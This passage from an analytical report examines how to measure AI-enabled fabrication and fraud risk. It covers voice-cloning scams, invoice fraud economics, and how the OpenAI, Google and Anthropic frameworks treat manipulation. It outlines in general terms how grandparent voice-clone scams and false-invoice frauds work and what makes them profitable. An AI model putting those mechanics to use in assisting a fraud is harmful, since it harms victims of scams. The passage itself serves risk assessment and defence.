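Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps, and only one, on child sexual abuse imagery, covered them all. They rated Musser's cost model well for naming the threat and stating its assumptions, but gave it no credit for steps 3 and 4. They objected that cheaper content is evidence of more harm only if somebody wants it, it works, and it gets past existing defences. They also expected distribution to cost far more than content, which is true of paid newspaper articles but not of comments posted from fake accounts.

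Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only risks that somebody has thought of and offers no way to weigh those risks against a model's benefits.

### The six steps applied to a cloned voice

For voice-cloning fraud, Kapoor and colleagues assessed a 2019 paper by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone. The paper only partly covered four of the six steps, and newer evidence fills some of the gaps.

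To phone an older person in a grandchild's voice and ask for bail money, a caller with no technical training needs a few seconds of the grandchild's speech, some family details and a way to collect the money. Fraudsters made such calls before voice cloning, using tears and a bad line to disguise the voice. The defences are also old. The grandparent can hang up and phone the grandchild, or a bank clerk can question an unusual withdrawal. Neither depends on spotting a fake, but a familiar voice may leave the grandparent too frightened to make the call or listen to the clerk.

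Analysts lack the evidence they need for step 4. They need to know how many more people pay when a scam uses a cloned voice, but listening tests show only that people often mistake clones for the real speaker. Bengio and colleagues found that most evidence of harm from fake content comes from databases of incidents, and that embarrassment keeps many victims of AI fraud from reporting it. Nobody seems to have published the success rates of the same scam with and without a cloned voice.

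The success rate could matter more than the cost. Suppose an ordinary scam call costs $3 and one in 200 works, so each success costs $600. Finding a recording and cloning the voice adds $2 per call. If one call in 100 now works, each success costs $500. AI has made each call two-thirds more expensive, but the same number of calls produces twice as many victims. Someone who tracked only the production cost would think the threat had become less serious.

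As for step 5, nobody can recall an open voice model once people have downloaded it. Detection software might help, but even the 94.5% accuracy that Müller and Choong achieved is too low for screening every phone call. If one call in 10,000 used a clone and the software misclassified 5.5% of calls, it would raise nearly 600 false alarms for each clone it caught. A family password is free and avoids this problem, but the family has to agree on it beforehand.

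The main uncertainty is whether AI will also conduct the conversation. The example assumes that a person makes every call, which limits how many people one fraudster can reach.

The result also depends on the baseline. A new open voice model could add a lot compared with a world without voice cloning, but it may add little to what existing commercial services offer, since listeners in Müller and Choong's game found commercial clones harder to detect than older kinds. Its main attraction for a fraudster would then be that nobody monitors its use.

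### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but removed it in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", with harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

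OpenAI says persuasion does not fit these criteria but does not say which ones it fails. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the measures OpenAI relies on instead, including rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion.

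Severity is probably the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet. It would take 8,000 frauds the size of the one against Arup to cause $200 billion in losses, and the harm from a forged letter that sways an election has no obvious dollar value. The harm also has to be immediate or irremediable, whereas people who have been persuaded can change their minds again.

Cost is part of OpenAI's "net new" criterion. A harm counts as new if nobody could have caused it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with older tools, such as those available in 2021. A propaganda campaign that became affordable only because the cost of a post fell from 40 cents to one cent could qualify as new. OpenAI would still track it only if the harm were severe.

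OpenAI began covering manipulation in its official documents again in May 2026, largely because of the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore covers influence operations and election interference. For hacking, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI sets three risk tiers each and estimates the severity and probability of harm. It does neither for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework, which excludes persuasion, remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

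OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better way to deal with influence operations than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable, because a laboratory test can't include the operator's accounts, budget or contacts at a newspaper. But OpenAI can monitor only its own users, and it learns about a new capability only after some of them have begun to misuse it.

The legal framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A million thefts of $1,000 each would also total $1 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. Cheap fabrications are more likely to cause many small thefts than one enormous theft.

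### Google tests minds, Anthropic studies attacks

Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it. This must also result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach it, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond.

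To measure this ability, Google DeepMind (2026) records people's attitudes, randomly assigns them to an AI or a non-AI condition, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. It looks at how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it. These measures are closer to harm than a production cost would be. But the threshold concerns people who interact with the model, so it doesn't seem to cover a model that forges a letter for someone else to send.

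Google does include cost in another threshold, for automating AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". An equivalent test for propaganda could compare the cost of using a model, including the wages of the people who check its work, with the cost of a troll farm.

In the hacking section of its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, which illustrates speed. Another took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider, which illustrates scale. Depth is less clearly defined, but seems to include the specialist knowledge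 that AI gives an attacker.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals, but it gives no hours or wages to support this. It also has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI, so it relies on its investigators' judgement of what such attacks used to require. The same approach could mislead if applied to propaganda. DCWeekly would rate well for speed and scale after it adopted AI, even though most of its extra articles were filler.

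Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't measure the labour or money needed to make a convincing fabrication. To assess manipulation, Google measures changes in attitudes and behaviour, while OpenAI relies mainly on finding misuse after release. Anthropic judges how much faster attackers worked with AI, and how much further and deeper they got.

Google and OpenAI also consider what is already available elsewhere. Google's view is that a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

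These comparisons make sense for a single release but can hide a gradual change. If each of ten releases cuts the cost of a fabrication by 20%, no single cut looks decisive, but together they lower the cost by 89%. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, would show the total drop.

### How strong is the evidence, according to the International AI Safety Report?

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to give governments a shared scientific assessment. They consider AI's use in scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. They conclude that in experiments AI content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that AI's use for manipulation outside the laboratory is documented but not yet widespread.

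They also rate AI's part in recent trends, in a table mainly about cyberattacks:

| Threat | Trend, 2024 to 2025 | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | Likely |
| Theft of data and credentials | Increase | Apparently limited, and probably secondary to other factors |
| Development of attacks | Increase | Apparent, but probably secondary to other factors |

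They use "very likely" to express their confidence that AI contributed to the increase, but they don't estimate by how much. For phishing, their reasons are that AI can clearly do the work and that several sources report criminals using it. This is good evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show how many attacks would have failed or never happened without AI.

One figure they cite suggests that AI plays a small role in public misinformation, since only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Full Fact's later figure of 24% covers a different selection of claims, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth in AI's share.

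The assessment covers research published before December 2025, so it predates the experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters and the Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI rated Category Five. Its judgement that AI persuades at least as well as non-experts is now too cautious, but its caution about effects outside the laboratory still seems right.

### The case for watching one number

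Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Production cost is useful here because anyone can start measuring it on the day a model is released, by looking up the model's price and timing how long people take to make 50 usable articles with it. Losses from fraud take much longer to appear in statistics, if victims report them at all.

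A cost in dollars also makes AI models easy to compare, as long as the task and the threshold for "convincing" stay the same. Measuring that cost properly would be cheap. At the US wage that Heiding and colleagues used, paying 20 people to write for a 40-hour week, with and without a model, would cost under $28,000. This would provide the measured speed-up that Musser's cost model lacked.

For some threats, making the fabrication is most of the attacker's work. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk of digitally altered sexual images of real people, because the models made such images much easier for non-experts to create. An image like that can harm its subject even if everybody knows it is fake, so its maker doesn't have to convince anyone.

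### Where that number misleads

Most fabrications, however, only work if they reach someone who believes them. An operator who can produce them at low cost may still lack accounts that platforms won't remove or an editor willing to print them.

The cost figure also doesn't show who gains access. If the price of a convincing video falls from $300 to $3, individuals can afford a steady supply for the first time. A further fall to three cents is the same percentage drop but gives access to far fewer new people. A government that already employs video editors might not change its plans after either fall. The average cost also leaves out skills, such as knowing the victim's language well enough to reject a bad draft.

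Once fabrications cost almost nothing to produce, their production cost is no longer useful for assessing risk. In the earlier example of AI-drafted invoices, each successful deception cost $775. Free production would lower that by only $25, while doubling the success rate would halve it.

Production cost is a good early warning while it is still high enough to stop some people from making fabrications. Short social media posts are already so cheap to produce that their cost gives little further warning, so success rates and delivery costs now deserve more attention. Production cost may still be informative for harder fabrications, such as a live video call or a set of 50 consistent company documents.

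### Two fake documents for 50 cents

Suppose an AI-generated taxi receipt and an AI-generated supplier invoice with the fraudster's bank details each cost 50 cents to make and check. The other figures are invented too.

| | Taxi receipt | Supplier invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Cost to deliver | $0 | $40 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 1% |
| Loss to the victim per success | $30 | $20,000 |
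| Expected loss per attempt | $27 | $200 |
| Fraudster's expected profit per attempt | $26.50 | $159.50 |
| Attempts per fraudster per year | 20 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss per fraudster per year | $540 | $200,000 |

The invoice fraudster fails 99 times in 100 but still causes about 370 times as much loss. If production became free, both would save 50 cents per attempt, which would hardly affect either one's decision.

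False invoices are the more harmful fraud and also the easier one to stop. If companies phoned their suppliers and caught nine in ten false invoices, the fraudster would expect to take only $20 per attempt, less than half the cost of making it. Phoning to check taxi receipts would seldom be worth the cost.

### What a threat model needs

A threat model sets out who might cause a harm, by what steps, and what limits them. For a fabrication, it needs at least five quantities besides the attacker's fixed costs:

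- **The cost for a particular audience.** A single price for "a fake identity card" is not enough, because an email recipient and a bank apply different checks.
- **The delivery cost.** This includes replacing whatever a platform removes.
- **The success rate.** Researchers need to measure it with and without AI, using the same pretext and similar targets. Success should mean a payment or a changed decision where possible, rather than a click.
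- **The payoff.** The attacker's gain determines whether the attempt is worthwhile, but the victim's loss can be much larger. In politics, the payoff may be continued funding from a sponsor.
- **The cost of checking.** It matters who pays this cost as well as how large it is. A platform has less reason to pay for checks when the losses fall on its users.

An analyst should estimate these quantities separately for each kind of attacker, because a trafficking gang, a government and a person with a laptop face different wages and have different access to victims. The quantities also affect one another. For example, a wave of fraud can make targets more careful.

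A company could use such figures directly to apply OpenAI's "net new" criterion. It might set a threshold of $500 per success for a particular fraud run by someone who doesn't speak the victim's language, if the same fraud would have cost that person $5,000 with the best tools of 2021. The company could then test whether a model brings the cost below that threshold. It would have reason to keep some results private, since a list of success rates by pretext would also help fraudsters.
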